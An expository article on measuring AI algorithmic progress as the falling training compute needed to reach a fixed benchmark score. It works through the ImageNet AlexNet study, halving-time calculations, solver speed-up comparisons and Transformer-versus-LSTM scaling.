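# Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score over time

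## What is measured, and the terms needed to follow it

One way to measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is to pick a score on a standard test and track, year by year, the least computation anyone has used to train a model that reaches it. When that amount falls, developers are getting the same result with less computation, through better algorithms, better training data or both. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied the method to image recognition and found a 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019. Other researchers have since applied it to language models. For these, the computation needed seems to fall several-fold each year, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, though the error bars on the published estimates run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

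### Training, and its cost in operations

The models are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training determines their values. A computer runs the network on an example, such as a photograph labelled "tabby cat", compares the output with the right answer, and computes a loss, a number that grows with the size of the mistake. It then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter affected the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced AlexNet, an image classifier with 60 million parameters that learned from 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories.

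Nearly all of this work consists of additions and multiplications. Each is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its training run. FLOPS (or FLOP/s) is the rate at which a chip performs these operations, so multiplying it by time gives a number of FLOP. A machine running at one petaFLOP ($10^{15}$ operations) per second performs 86,400 petaFLOP in a day, as *AI Sovereignty* (2026) explains. OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, gives its figures in teraFLOP/s-days, each a thousandth of that amount, or $8.64 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP.

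For an image classifier, Hernandez and Brown multiply the FLOP per training image by the number of images in an epoch and by the number of epochs. For example, a network that needs 2 billion FLOP per image and trains on 1.3 million images for 90 epochs uses about $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, or 2.7 teraFLOP/s-days. A faster chip would shorten the training time without changing the amount of compute.

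Even this count depends on which operations are included, so two researchers with different conventions could get slightly different totals for the same run. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated research on language models, includes a similar task, which is to minimise the training FLOP per token (a token is a word or a piece of one) while keeping the model's error on unseen text below 1.05 bits per byte. Its count includes the heavy matrix, convolution and attention operations but leaves out normalisation and parameter updates.

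### Scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers and a scoring rule. ImageNet, the source of the longest-running example of measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed score, is a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled images. The annual contest built on it used 1,000 categories and a fixed division of the images, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) reports that the 2012 version had 1.3 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for a final test whose labels the organisers withheld.

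Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's most confident guess is right. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right label is among its five most confident guesses. Hernandez and Brown set their target at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the level their own copy of AlexNet reached. The images and the scoring method stay the same, so scores from a 2012 model and a 2019 model are comparable.

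### The compute requirement

Write $C(m)$ for the training compute of a model $m$. The compute requirement for a target score $s$ at date $t$ is the smallest training compute among all models that someone had released by then and that score at least $s$:

$$C^*(s,t) = \min\{\,C(m) : \text{score}(m) \ge s,\ \text{release date}(m) \le t\,\}$$

A made-up history with a target of 80% shows how the definition behaves.

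| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Compute requirement for 80% after release (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2020 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 81% | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| B | January 2021 | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | 86% | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| C | January 2022 | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | 80% | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| D | January 2023 | 0.9 × 10¹⁷ | 77% | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| E | January 2024 | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | 80% | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ |

Model B has the highest score of the five but doesn't change the last column, because A had already reached 80% with less compute. Model D used the least compute but also has no effect, because it scored below 80%. Only A, C and E are record-setting models. The requirement has no value before January 2020 because no model had yet reached 80%.

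The compute requirement can never rise with time, because it is the minimum over a set of models that gains members as $t$ advances and never loses any. Evidence of progress therefore comes from the size and regularity of the drops, not from the fact that the curve only steps down.

Published models give only an upper bound on the compute that a score really needs. Someone may have reached it for less and kept quiet, or published in a place where nobody looked. OpenAI said as much when it put its list of records online, and asked readers to send in the ones it had missed. A larger gap comes from what developers try to do. Few people set out to reach a seven-year-old score as cheaply as possible; they tune their models for the best final result. Hernandez and Brown ran most of their models on suggested settings with little tuning, and expected that more tuning would have brought the later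 figures down further. (The bound also presumes a correct count. If an estimate of $C(m)$ is too low, or omits computation that the model depended on, the true requirement may lie above it.)

### Halving time

To turn a fall into a rate, assume that the requirement declines exponentially, so that it halves in every period of length $h$. After a time $T$ it has gone from $C_{\text{start}}$ to

$$C_{\text{end}} = C_{\text{start}} \times 2^{-T/h}$$

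Dividing by $C_{\text{start}}$, taking logarithms and solving for $h$ gives the halving time:

$$h = \frac{T \ln 2}{\ln(C_{\text{start}}/C_{\text{end}})}$$

In the table, the compute requirement fell 16-fold in four years. Since 16 is $2^4$, it halved four times in 48 months, so $h$ is 12 months. Some authors instead give the time it takes efficiency to double, which is the same number because efficiency doubles when the compute requirement halves.

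Others prefer an annual factor, $(C_{\text{start}}/C_{\text{end}})^{1/T}$ with $T$ in years, which here is a factor of 2 per year. The base-10 logarithm of that factor is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, here 0.30.

| Halving time | Times per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| 16 months | 1.7 | 0.23 |
| 12 months | 2 | 0.30 |
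| 9 months | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 6 months | 4 | 0.60 |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 1.0 |

Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score falls about 10-fold per year for language models when all training compute is included, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. That is a halving time of about 3.6 months, with an interval of about 2 to 12 months.

Taking the logarithm reduces the effect of errors in the compute figures but does not remove it. If the true fall in the made-up case were 32-fold, the halving time would be 9.6 months, and if it were 8-fold, 16 months. Each compute figure is only an upper bound on what was needed, so the ratio between two of them can be too high or too low. If model A used four times as much compute as it needed and model E wasted none, methods improved only 4-fold and the halving time is 24 months. If model E wasted compute and model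 A did not, the 16-fold figure would be too low.

### Why hold the score fixed

Research papers more often report progress as a higher score, frequently without stating the compute used. But equal gains in accuracy can represent very different amounts of progress. Hernandez and Brown observe that going from 94.99% to 99.99% is a much greater achievement than going from 89% to 94%, though each is a gain of five points. The first reduces the error rate about 500-fold, while the second reduces it by less than half.

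Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, argued that when progress slows on one measure, it is always accelerating on some other. For example, as a chess program gets repeatedly faster, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, while its playing strength in standard rating points grows linearly. Progress in chess programs therefore appears to accelerate on the first measure but not on the second.

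The ratio of the compute two methods need to reach the same result has a plain meaning. Computer scientists have long compared sorting methods this way. To sort a list of $n$ items, quicksort needs about $n \log n$ operations on average, while many other methods need $n^2$. For a million items, that is roughly a 50,000-fold difference, ignoring constant factors. Such ratios can also be compared across fields. OpenAI compared its efficiency trend with the doubling times for DNA sequencing (10 months), transistor density (two years) and solar energy (six years).

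The ratio applies to one score on one test, and the compute needed to reach 90% need not fall as fast as the compute needed to reach 80%. The ratio also leaves out the ingenuity that went into reaching the score for the first time, so it measures what is usually called catch-up progress, not frontier progress.

### Earlier measurements outside machine learning

Grace's report covered solvers for logic problems, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, mixed-integer programming, and some kinds of machine learning. In these areas, better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. Grace advised treating many such estimates as optimistic, since people tend to write about problems where progress has been fast.

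Mixed-integer programming had the cleanest data. It is the task of finding the best plan under constraints when some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, ran 1,892 real-world problems through twelve successive versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver, on identical machines. Bixby took the geometric mean of the speed-ups between each pair of consecutive versions, then multiplied these means together to get a total speed-up of over 29,000 times. Later releases of Gurobi, a rival solver that started out about level with the last CPLEX version in the test, added a further factor of 16.2.

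The combined factor is about 470,000. Over 21 years, the formula above gives a halving time of 13 months, the figure Hernandez and Brown quote. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) extended the series to a factor of 1.1 million since 1991, or 1.8 times per year, a halving time of about 14 months. Hernandez and Brown also mention that Bixby ran Gurobi and had a reason to want a large number.

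Bixby stopped every run at 30,000 seconds and recorded that time for any problem still unsolved. If an old version would have needed 300,000 seconds and a new one takes 3, the recorded gain is 10,000-fold instead of the real 100,000-fold. Hernandez and Brown conclude that the cap makes the old solvers look faster than they were, so the overall estimate is conservative.

That may be right, but the effect is alarmingly large. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, cite a direct comparison of the first and last CPLEX versions in Bixby's chain, on a similar set of problems and with the same time limit. The speed-up was 67.9 over 16 years, a halving time of 32 months. The old version solved only 15% of the problems in time, so it hit the limit on most of them. In Bixby's chain, a problem counts towards a link only if at least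 one of the two neighbouring versions can solve it. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two estimates.

Koch and colleagues had the same difficulty when they compared solvers from around 2001 and 2020. On problems that both generations could solve within a day, algorithms had become about 50 times faster. When they included the unsolved problems from one standard collection and used the time limit as their solving time, the speed-up was 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. They preferred to report the 50-fold speed-up and, separately, the 62% of problems in that collection that only the new solvers could solve.

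The compute requirement avoids the cap because the series begins only when a model has reached the score. Hernandez and Brown draw this contrast.

### Two quantities that look similar

The first is the best score available for a fixed amount of compute. On a graph with compute on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical, better methods move the curve left (the same score for less compute) and up (a higher score for the same compute). Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect, though they put dollars on the horizontal axis. Grace's publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the upward shift to define algorithmic progress in its announcement, *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released*, as "better performance per fixed amount of computing hardware".

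Converting a compute saving into a score gain requires the slope of the curve relating score to compute. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points, a 16-fold saving is equivalent to a gain of 6 points at fixed compute. Near the top of a benchmark, where a tenfold increase might add half a point, the same saving is equivalent to 0.6 points. Epoch AI converts a score gain into a compute saving by comparing two OpenAI language models, GPT-3 and the much later gpt-oss-20b, which used the same amount of training compute. The later model does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. To convert that difference into an efficiency gain, Epoch AI also needed an estimate of how MMLU scores rise with compute. The resulting gain is 2 to 5 times per year.

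The other quantity is the dollar cost of training, which also depends on chip prices, cloud providers' rates and how fully a program uses the hardware. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to reach 92.9% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet fell 10-fold over about four years. Entrants to DawnBench, a public contest, cut the dollar cost of the same result 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, in less time.

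The dollar cost of reaching a fixed score depends on both the compute required and the price of compute, so when both fall exponentially, their rates of decline add. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and that the computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Since $1/9 + 1/24$ is about $1/6.5$, the dollar cost should have halved roughly every six and a half months. They also report that the actual cost fell from over 1,000 dollars in 2017 to 5 dollars in 2021, a halving time of 6.3 months or a little less. The two figures are closer than one should expect, since they cover different periods and the calculation leaves out cloud prices and hardware use, but they show how a nine-month halving time in compute can become a halving time of about six months in dollars.

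## The ImageNet study: compute to match AlexNet, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown retrained 15 well-known image classifiers with public code, including AlexNet, on the same ImageNet images and noted when each one reached AlexNet's accuracy. They had to do this because a paper on a new classifier normally reports its accuracy at the end of training, not how much compute it had used when it passed an older network's score. They got the figures for a sixteenth classifier, EfficientNet, from one of its developers.

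### Design

AlexNet made a good baseline because it had set off the wave of interest in neural networks, and because researchers were still using ImageNet seven years later, which allowed a long series of measurements. Hernandez and Brown set the target at 79.1%, the score their own copy of AlexNet reached. The original AlexNet paper reported 83.0%.

Most of the code came from the example models for PyTorch, a widely used programming library. Every retrained network processed images in batches of 256 on a 90-epoch schedule and used the same rule for updating its parameters. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, started at 0.1 for most networks and at 0.01 for AlexNet's early successors VGG and GoogLeNet. To check these choices, Hernandez and Brown trained one network, ResNet-18, with other starting rates and other total reductions in the rate, and the suggested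 settings did best. They made one important change, lowering the learning rate more smoothly for every network except AlexNet. This change often cut the measured compute by a factor of 2 to 4.

Some of the study's retrained networks came closer to their originally published accuracy than others. ResNet-50 finished at 92.8% top-5 accuracy, compared with 93.3% in its original paper, while VGG-11 finished at 86.8%, compared with 93.0%. Some of the gap comes from testing, because Hernandez and Brown scored each network on a single central crop of each image and some of the original papers did not. A network that finished with lower accuracy than its original may also have taken longer to reach AlexNet's 79.1%, in which case the study overstates the compute it needed.

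The count for each network stops at the first crossing, the point in the training run at which the model first reaches the target score. The compute is again the product of epochs, images per epoch and operations per image. OpenAI's published totals also include a factor of 3, because working backwards through a network takes about twice as many operations as running it forwards. The factor cancels out of any comparison between two networks. AlexNet needed 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image, so

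$$3 \times 90 \times (0.77 \times 10^9) \times (1.28 \times 10^6) \approx 2.7 \times 10^{17}\text{ FLOP},$$

or 3.1 teraFLOP/s-days. (The paper's appendix prints 266, a slip in the units that leaves the ratios intact.) EfficientNet-b0, the smallest EfficientNet, needed 4 epochs at 0.39 billion operations per image, which comes to 0.069 teraFLOP/s-days. The ratio of the two is 44.

### The record-setting models

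Six of the 16 networks set a record. The dates and compute totals below come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public list of records ("SOTA" means "state of the art"). The other columns come from the paper.

| Model | Date | Training compute (teraFLOP/s-days) | Epochs to target | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper epochs | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
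| AlexNet | 1 June 2012 | 3.1 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 17 September 2014 | 0.71 | 8 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 17 April 2017 | 0.28 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3 July 2017 | 0.15 | 24 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 30 June 2018 | 0.12 | 20 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 28 May 2019 | 0.069 | 4 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The records came at irregular intervals. GoogLeNet's stood for 31 months and MobileNet's for eleven weeks.

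The total gain is the product of two factors, the reduction in arithmetic per image and the reduction in training epochs. The product improves from record to record, but neither factor follows a trend of its own. GoogLeNet did 2.6 times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet, a gain of 0.38 on that factor, but it needed so few epochs that it used 4.3 times less compute overall. ShuffleNet v1 needed more than twice as many epochs as MobileNet but used less total compute, because it did a quarter as much arithmetic per image. EfficientNet-b0 did almost three times as much arithmetic per image as ShuffleNet v2 but needed only a fifth of the epochs.

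Hernandez and Brown call the saving in epochs "data efficiency", which can mislead because every epoch uses the same 1.28 million photographs. A network that matches AlexNet's score in 4 epochs has trained on each photograph fewer times, but nobody has shown that it could reach that score with fewer photographs. The saving also depends on how long the baseline ran. AlexNet was within half a point of its final score after 62 epochs, and using that as the baseline would give a total gain of 30-fold.

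Halving the operations per image need not have halved the training time or cost, at least for EfficientNet. According to *On the Efficiency of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), EfficientNet made poor use of the graphics chips of its day, even with the best software available. Early networks consisted mostly of layers that do a lot of arithmetic on each number they fetch from memory, which can keep a chip almost fully busy. Later designs used layers that need far fewer operations but leave the chip waiting for data more of the time.

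### Later networks that cost more

Two of the newer networks needed more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's own score, and several others beat AlexNet without setting a record.

| Model | Epochs to target | Billion operations per image | Compute relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 (2014) | 12 | 7.98 | 1.38 |
| Wide ResNet-50 (2016) | 7 | 11.46 | 1.16 |
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
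| ResNet-50 (2015) | 8 | 3.86 | 0.45 |
| SqueezeNet v1.1 (2016) | 53 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| MobileNet v2 (2018) | 16 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

VGG-11 matched AlexNet's accuracy after 12 epochs, compared with AlexNet's 90, but used ten times as much compute per image. Its developers wanted the best final accuracy, and it finished well above AlexNet. But when Hernandez and Brown plotted accuracy against compute, they found that VGG-11 needed more compute than AlexNet at every level of accuracy AlexNet reached. Wide ResNet-50 is a more extreme case, with 13 times fewer epochs than AlexNet but 15 times the compute per image.

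ResNet-50, perhaps the most influential design of the period, never held the record, because GoogLeNet had already reached the target with about half the compute. Part of that gap came from ResNet-50's size. When Hernandez and Brown made it shallower and narrower and used smaller images, to suit the easier target, it needed 2.1 times less compute. That would be about 4.7 times less than AlexNet and slightly less than GoogLeNet. The list of records therefore depends on which sizes people happened to publish as well as which designs were better.

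### Halving time and Moore's law

The end points of the series are 1 June 2012 and 28 May 2019, which are 83.9 months apart. With a 44-fold fall, the halving time is

$$h = \frac{83.9 \times \ln 2}{\ln 44} \approx 15.4\text{ months}.$$

Hernandez and Brown report 16 months without saying how they got it. A fit through all the records or generous rounding could account for the difference, which is small in any case: at exactly 16 months, the fall over seven years would be 38-fold. (The paper's summary table gives the period as six years, which must be a slip, since 44-fold in six years would mean a halving time of 13 months.)

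Hernandez and Brown retrained every network in the series uniformly except EfficientNet, whose figures came from its developers. Leaving EfficientNet out hardly changes the rate. The series then ends with ShuffleNet v2 in June 2018, and compute falls 25-fold in 73 months, a halving time of 15.7 months.

OpenAI compares the result with Moore's law, taken here to mean that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years. Over seven years that makes 3.5 doublings, or 11-fold, against 44-fold for algorithms. The comparison is fair, but the two multiples exaggerate the lead. A 44-fold gain is about 5.5 doublings, so algorithms improved roughly one and a half times as fast as hardware. The 11-fold figure also comes from a rule of thumb, not from measured chip prices, and OpenAI notes that the hardware trend had recently slowed, in which case the real lead was wider.

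If both figures are right, the two gains together would have made AlexNet-level performance nearly 500 times cheaper over the seven years. Hernandez and Brown use the same reasoning, much more speculatively, to estimate that the effective compute of the largest training runs rose by a factor of 7.5 million.

Most researchers who saw the result found it surprisingly large. Many had expected something closer to 10-fold, Hernandez said in an interview with Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*. Hernandez also thought that people often distort a number once they start competing on it, so this measure might be more reliable because nobody had yet tried to optimise it.

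### A higher target, and other tasks

Hernandez and Brown also did what they describe as a shallow check of whether the rate measured at 79.1% holds at a harder score, using ResNet-50's 92.9% as the target. EfficientNet-b1, one size up from b0, reached it in 71 epochs. They report a 10-fold fall in the compute needed for this score, with a halving time of 17 months, and were surprised that this was so close to the 16 months found at 79.1%.

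The published numbers are not quite consistent. A 10-fold fall in four years implies a halving time of 14 months, not 17. OpenAI also lists 17 teraFLOP/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, which would be a 23-fold fall. The 0.75 figure probably leaves out the backward pass, which would triple it. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) puts EfficientNet-b1 at 1.40 billion operations per image and AlexNet at 1.42 billion. That is nearly twice Hernandez and Brown's figure for AlexNet, so by their counting method EfficientNet-b1 needs 0.7 or 0.8 billion. Over 71 epochs, the forward passes then take about 0.75 teraFLOP/s-days, and all of training takes somewhat over 2.

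On that reading, compute fell 7- or 8-fold over four years, which gives a halving time of 16 or 17 months, as published. OpenAI's list also dates ResNet-50 to January 2015, although the paper appeared that December, and the later date gives a halving time of 14 or 15 months. The rates at the two targets therefore seem similar, but the comparison at the higher target rests on only one pair of networks, so it is weak evidence that the rate is the same at every level.

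Hernandez and Brown also looked briefly at the compute needed to run a trained network on one image. ShuffleNet matched AlexNet with 18 times fewer operations after five years, a halving time of 15 months. EfficientNet-b0 matched ResNet-50 with 10 times fewer operations after three and a half years, a halving time of 13 months.

Outside image recognition they found faster rates.

| Task | Earlier system | Later system | Fall in compute | Period | Halving time |
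|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer (base) | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation | GNMT | Transformer (big) | 9-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

Seq2Seq and GNMT were early neural translation systems. The Transformer is the network design that most later language models use. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned Go by playing against themselves. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a team video game, and beat the world champions.

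Each row compares only two systems. Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota results cover short periods and each come mostly from one research group, whereas a large scientific community contributed to the ImageNet results. They therefore place the Go and Dota rates in a different regime from the ImageNet rate.

The Dota row is the hardest to interpret. The original system trained for ten months while the game's publisher changed the rules roughly every two weeks, so some of its compute went into relearning the game. The rerun started from scratch on the final version, so part of the 5-fold saving is not algorithmic, and Hernandez and Brown could not say how much. The interval is also uncertain, since OpenAI's announcement gives it as three months, which would lengthen the halving time from 25 days to about 39. The 61-fold gain in translation is better evidence because it spans three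 years and different teams, but it mostly measures the effect of a single invention.

### Which innovations deserve the credit

Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold gain to five innovations. They say they did not measure how much each one contributed, which would require removing one feature at a time from the successful networks while holding their size fixed.

Batch normalisation rescales the values passing between layers to keep them in a steady range. Its inventors reported that it cut the compute needed to match Inception, a network of GoogLeNet's type, by a factor of 14. Hernandez and Brown tried a few times to train a ShuffleNet without it, and the network learned nothing, though they suspect that choosing the starting parameters carefully would have allowed it to train.

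Hernandez and Brown don't measure the gain from residual connections, which let a layer's input skip past the layer and rejoin its output, but they note that ShuffleNet and EfficientNet both have them. Sparsity means connecting each unit to only some of the units in the previous layer. GoogLeNet's designers named it as their main inspiration, so Hernandez and Brown credit sparsity with at least GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold gain. If sparsity, normalisation and residual connections explain all of ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain, a 4.3-fold gain from sparsity leaves 5.8-fold for normalisation and residual connections combined.

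The most direct evidence is for scaling, which means choosing a network of the right size for the target. Shrinking ResNet-50 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 2.1. The remaining innovation is architecture search, in which a program tries many designs. EfficientNet's developers gave it much of the credit, and ShuffleNet v2 took 1.8 times as much compute to train as EfficientNet, not counting the compute used in the search.

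These factors cannot all be both correct and independent. Multiplying 14, 4.3, 2.1 and 1.8 gives more than 200, about five times the gain to be explained, even without counting residual connections. Either the innovations overlap or some of the factors are too high for this target. Hernandez and Brown expect gains to combine in ways that are hard to predict, and they add that a method's inventors have an incentive to stress its novelty. The list is a reasonable guess about which innovations mattered, but it can't establish what share of the progress each one contributed.

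### The public tracker

OpenAI intended its list of records to extend the series. Its four targets were AlexNet's and ResNet-50's scores on ImageNet and Seq2Seq's and GNMT's scores on translation. Anyone who knew of a result that reached a target with less compute could submit it by adding a row to the tables and the supporting calculation to a folder. For the image targets, the network could train only on ImageNet, with no other images or human captions, though automatic alterations such as cropping were allowed. For translation, OpenAI allowed any training data for the time being.

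The list's tables contain only OpenAI's own twelve entries, with none from volunteers, and the folder for supporting calculations contains a placeholder file. The list's repository was created on 13 April 2020 and last changed on 1 June, seven weeks later. An index of open-source projects showed no further changes as of January 2025. Volunteers may not have contributed because the rules required a fair amount of work and offered little beyond a credit.

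### Later work on ImageNet

No one seems to have added a new record-setting model to the AlexNet series since, and recent publications still quote the original result. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeats the 44-fold fall in compute and the 16-month halving time. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) takes its historical rate of algorithmic progress from the same halving time.

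The nearest thing to a successor is *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), which analyzes published results instead of retraining models. Erdil and Besiroglu collected the published accuracy, estimated compute and number of training images for roughly a hundred ImageNet models, then fitted an equation that predicts accuracy from compute, data and year of publication. Dividing the effect of the year by the effect of compute gives how much less compute a later model needs for the same accuracy. They estimated that the compute needed halves every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still relies on this figure for ImageNet.

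Halving times of nine and 16 months are compatible, given that interval, but Erdil and Besiroglu suggest two reasons why their figure is lower. The first is that AlexNet's score is an easy target, which makes progress look slower. Their own model gives this little support, because at 60% top-1 accuracy, near AlexNet's level, it yields a halving time of 7.7 months, still about half of Hernandez and Brown's. The second is that the retrained copies benefited from modern software, which would make the old networks look better than they were. Better starting parameters could have that effect, and Hernandez and Brown believe their copy of AlexNet had them. Faster code would not, because it shortens the training time without changing the number of operations.

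The choice of models probably matters too. Erdil and Besiroglu left out retrained copies and any network designed by architecture search, which excludes EfficientNet. The two studies therefore rest on largely different evidence, so their rough agreement is more convincing than it would be if they had shared a dataset. Hernandez later said in Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023) that 16 months underestimated progress and that later work pointed to something like nine or twelve months.

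People have kept making image classifiers more efficient to train, but they tend to measure the saving in time. *FFCV* (Leclerc, Ilyas and colleagues, 2023) speeds up ImageNet training by removing delays in loading the pictures, and reports accuracy against training time. Faster loading doesn't change the number of operations, so it would not show up in Hernandez and Brown's series.

A closer match is CIFAR-10, a much smaller benchmark of tiny images in ten categories. Jordan's *cifar10-airbench* collects record-setting training programs and their operation counts. One program reaches 96% accuracy with 3.1 petaFLOP, about a tenth of the 32.3 petaFLOP that standard ResNet-18 training uses to reach the same score.

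## What counts as reaching the same score

Hernandez and Brown found nearly the same halving time at AlexNet's score and at ResNet-50's, which suggests that the choice of target matters little. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the measured gain depends heavily on the target. Newer methods look only slightly better on an easy target, because older methods can reach it with modestly more compute. If the target is hard, older methods may need far more compute or may never reach it, so the measured gain can be arbitrarily large.

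They illustrate this with the equation they fitted to published ImageNet results.

| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

The halving times differ by more than a factor of ten, but almost all of the difference comes from the last row. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time falls by less than a third. AlexNet's and ResNet-50's scores correspond to roughly 60% and 76% top-1 accuracy, and over that range the equation gives rates within about 10% of each other. The table is therefore consistent with Hernandez and Brown's findings.

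The last row is so different because the equation puts a ceiling on accuracy. It predicts accuracy as the product of two factors, each between 0 and 1. One factor rises with compute and the year, and the other rises with the number of training images and the year. For a 2012 network trained on AlexNet's 1.28 million images, the second factor is about 0.86, so the network's accuracy can't exceed about 86% with any amount of compute. The ceiling rises slightly every year, which greatly reduces the compute needed to reach a target close to it. If the ceiling didn't rise, the equation would give a halving time of about eight months at every target. Erdil and Besiroglu's logic is right, since a method that levels off below the target can't reach it with any amount of compute. But their estimate of the yearly rise is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the factor of ten is weak evidence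 about how much the target matters on ImageNet in practice.

### When the saving depends on the target

Researchers who train a series of language models with the same method and increasing compute usually find that the loss falls as a power of compute:

$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $E$ is the irreducible loss, which no model can eliminate because text is partly unpredictable. $A$ and $\alpha$ depend on the method. On log-log axes, a graph of $L - E$ against $C$ is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$.

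Give the old method the constants $A_1$ and $\alpha_1$ and the new one $A_2$ and $\alpha_2$, and set the target at a distance $\ell$ above the irreducible loss. Solving for the compute each method needs and dividing gives the saving:

$$\frac{C_1}{C_2} = \frac{(A_1/\ell)^{1/\alpha_1}}{(A_2/\ell)^{1/\alpha_2}} = \frac{A_1^{1/\alpha_1}}{A_2^{1/\alpha_2}}\;\ell^{\,1/\alpha_2 - 1/\alpha_1}$$

If the lines are parallel, $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2$ and $\ell$ drops out, so the saving is the same at every target. If the new method's line is steeper, the exponent of $\ell$ is negative and the saving grows as the target gets harder.

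Lines with different slopes also cross somewhere, and for targets easier than the crossing point the new method needs more compute than the old one. Something like this happened with VGG-11, which needed more compute than AlexNet at every accuracy AlexNet reached but achieved a much higher final accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu mention another case, in which a miniature Vision Transformer, a recent design for image recognition, did poorly when the researcher Andrej Karpathy gave it only as much compute as a network from 1989.

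### Transformers and LSTMs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured these slopes for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. They trained Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

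The slope was 0.093 for a modern Transformer, 0.089 for one built roughly to the original 2017 recipe, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformer lines are almost parallel, so the refinements that separate them save about the same at any target in this range. The LSTM's line is clearly shallower. At a loss of 5.3, which the modern Transformer reaches with about $10^{15}$ FLOP, its saving over the LSTM was 7.9-fold. At a loss of 4.4, which takes about $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, the saving was 29-fold. (In an earlier version of the paper, the figures were 6.3 and 26.)

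The formula accounts for the difference. Gundlach and colleagues put the irreducible loss at 1.9, so the targets lie 3.4 and 2.5 above it, and the saving should grow by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{3.4}{2.5}\right)^{1/0.067\,-\,1/0.093} \approx 3.6,$$

which is close to the reported ratio of 29 to 7.9. Spread over 2012 to 2023, the period they study, a 7.9-fold saving gives a halving time of 44 months and a 29-fold saving gives 27 months. The two methods are the same in both cases, and only the target has changed.

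These models are tiny, which leaves several things uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues took the savings from the fitted lines. When they used individual training runs at the easier target, the saving was 5.9-fold. The harder target may also lie beyond the LSTM data. On the fitted line, an LSTM needs about $8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, but the largest LSTM run used about $10^{17}$, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. LSTMs might also do better with more careful scaling, since researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well and nobody has made a comparable effort for LSTMs.

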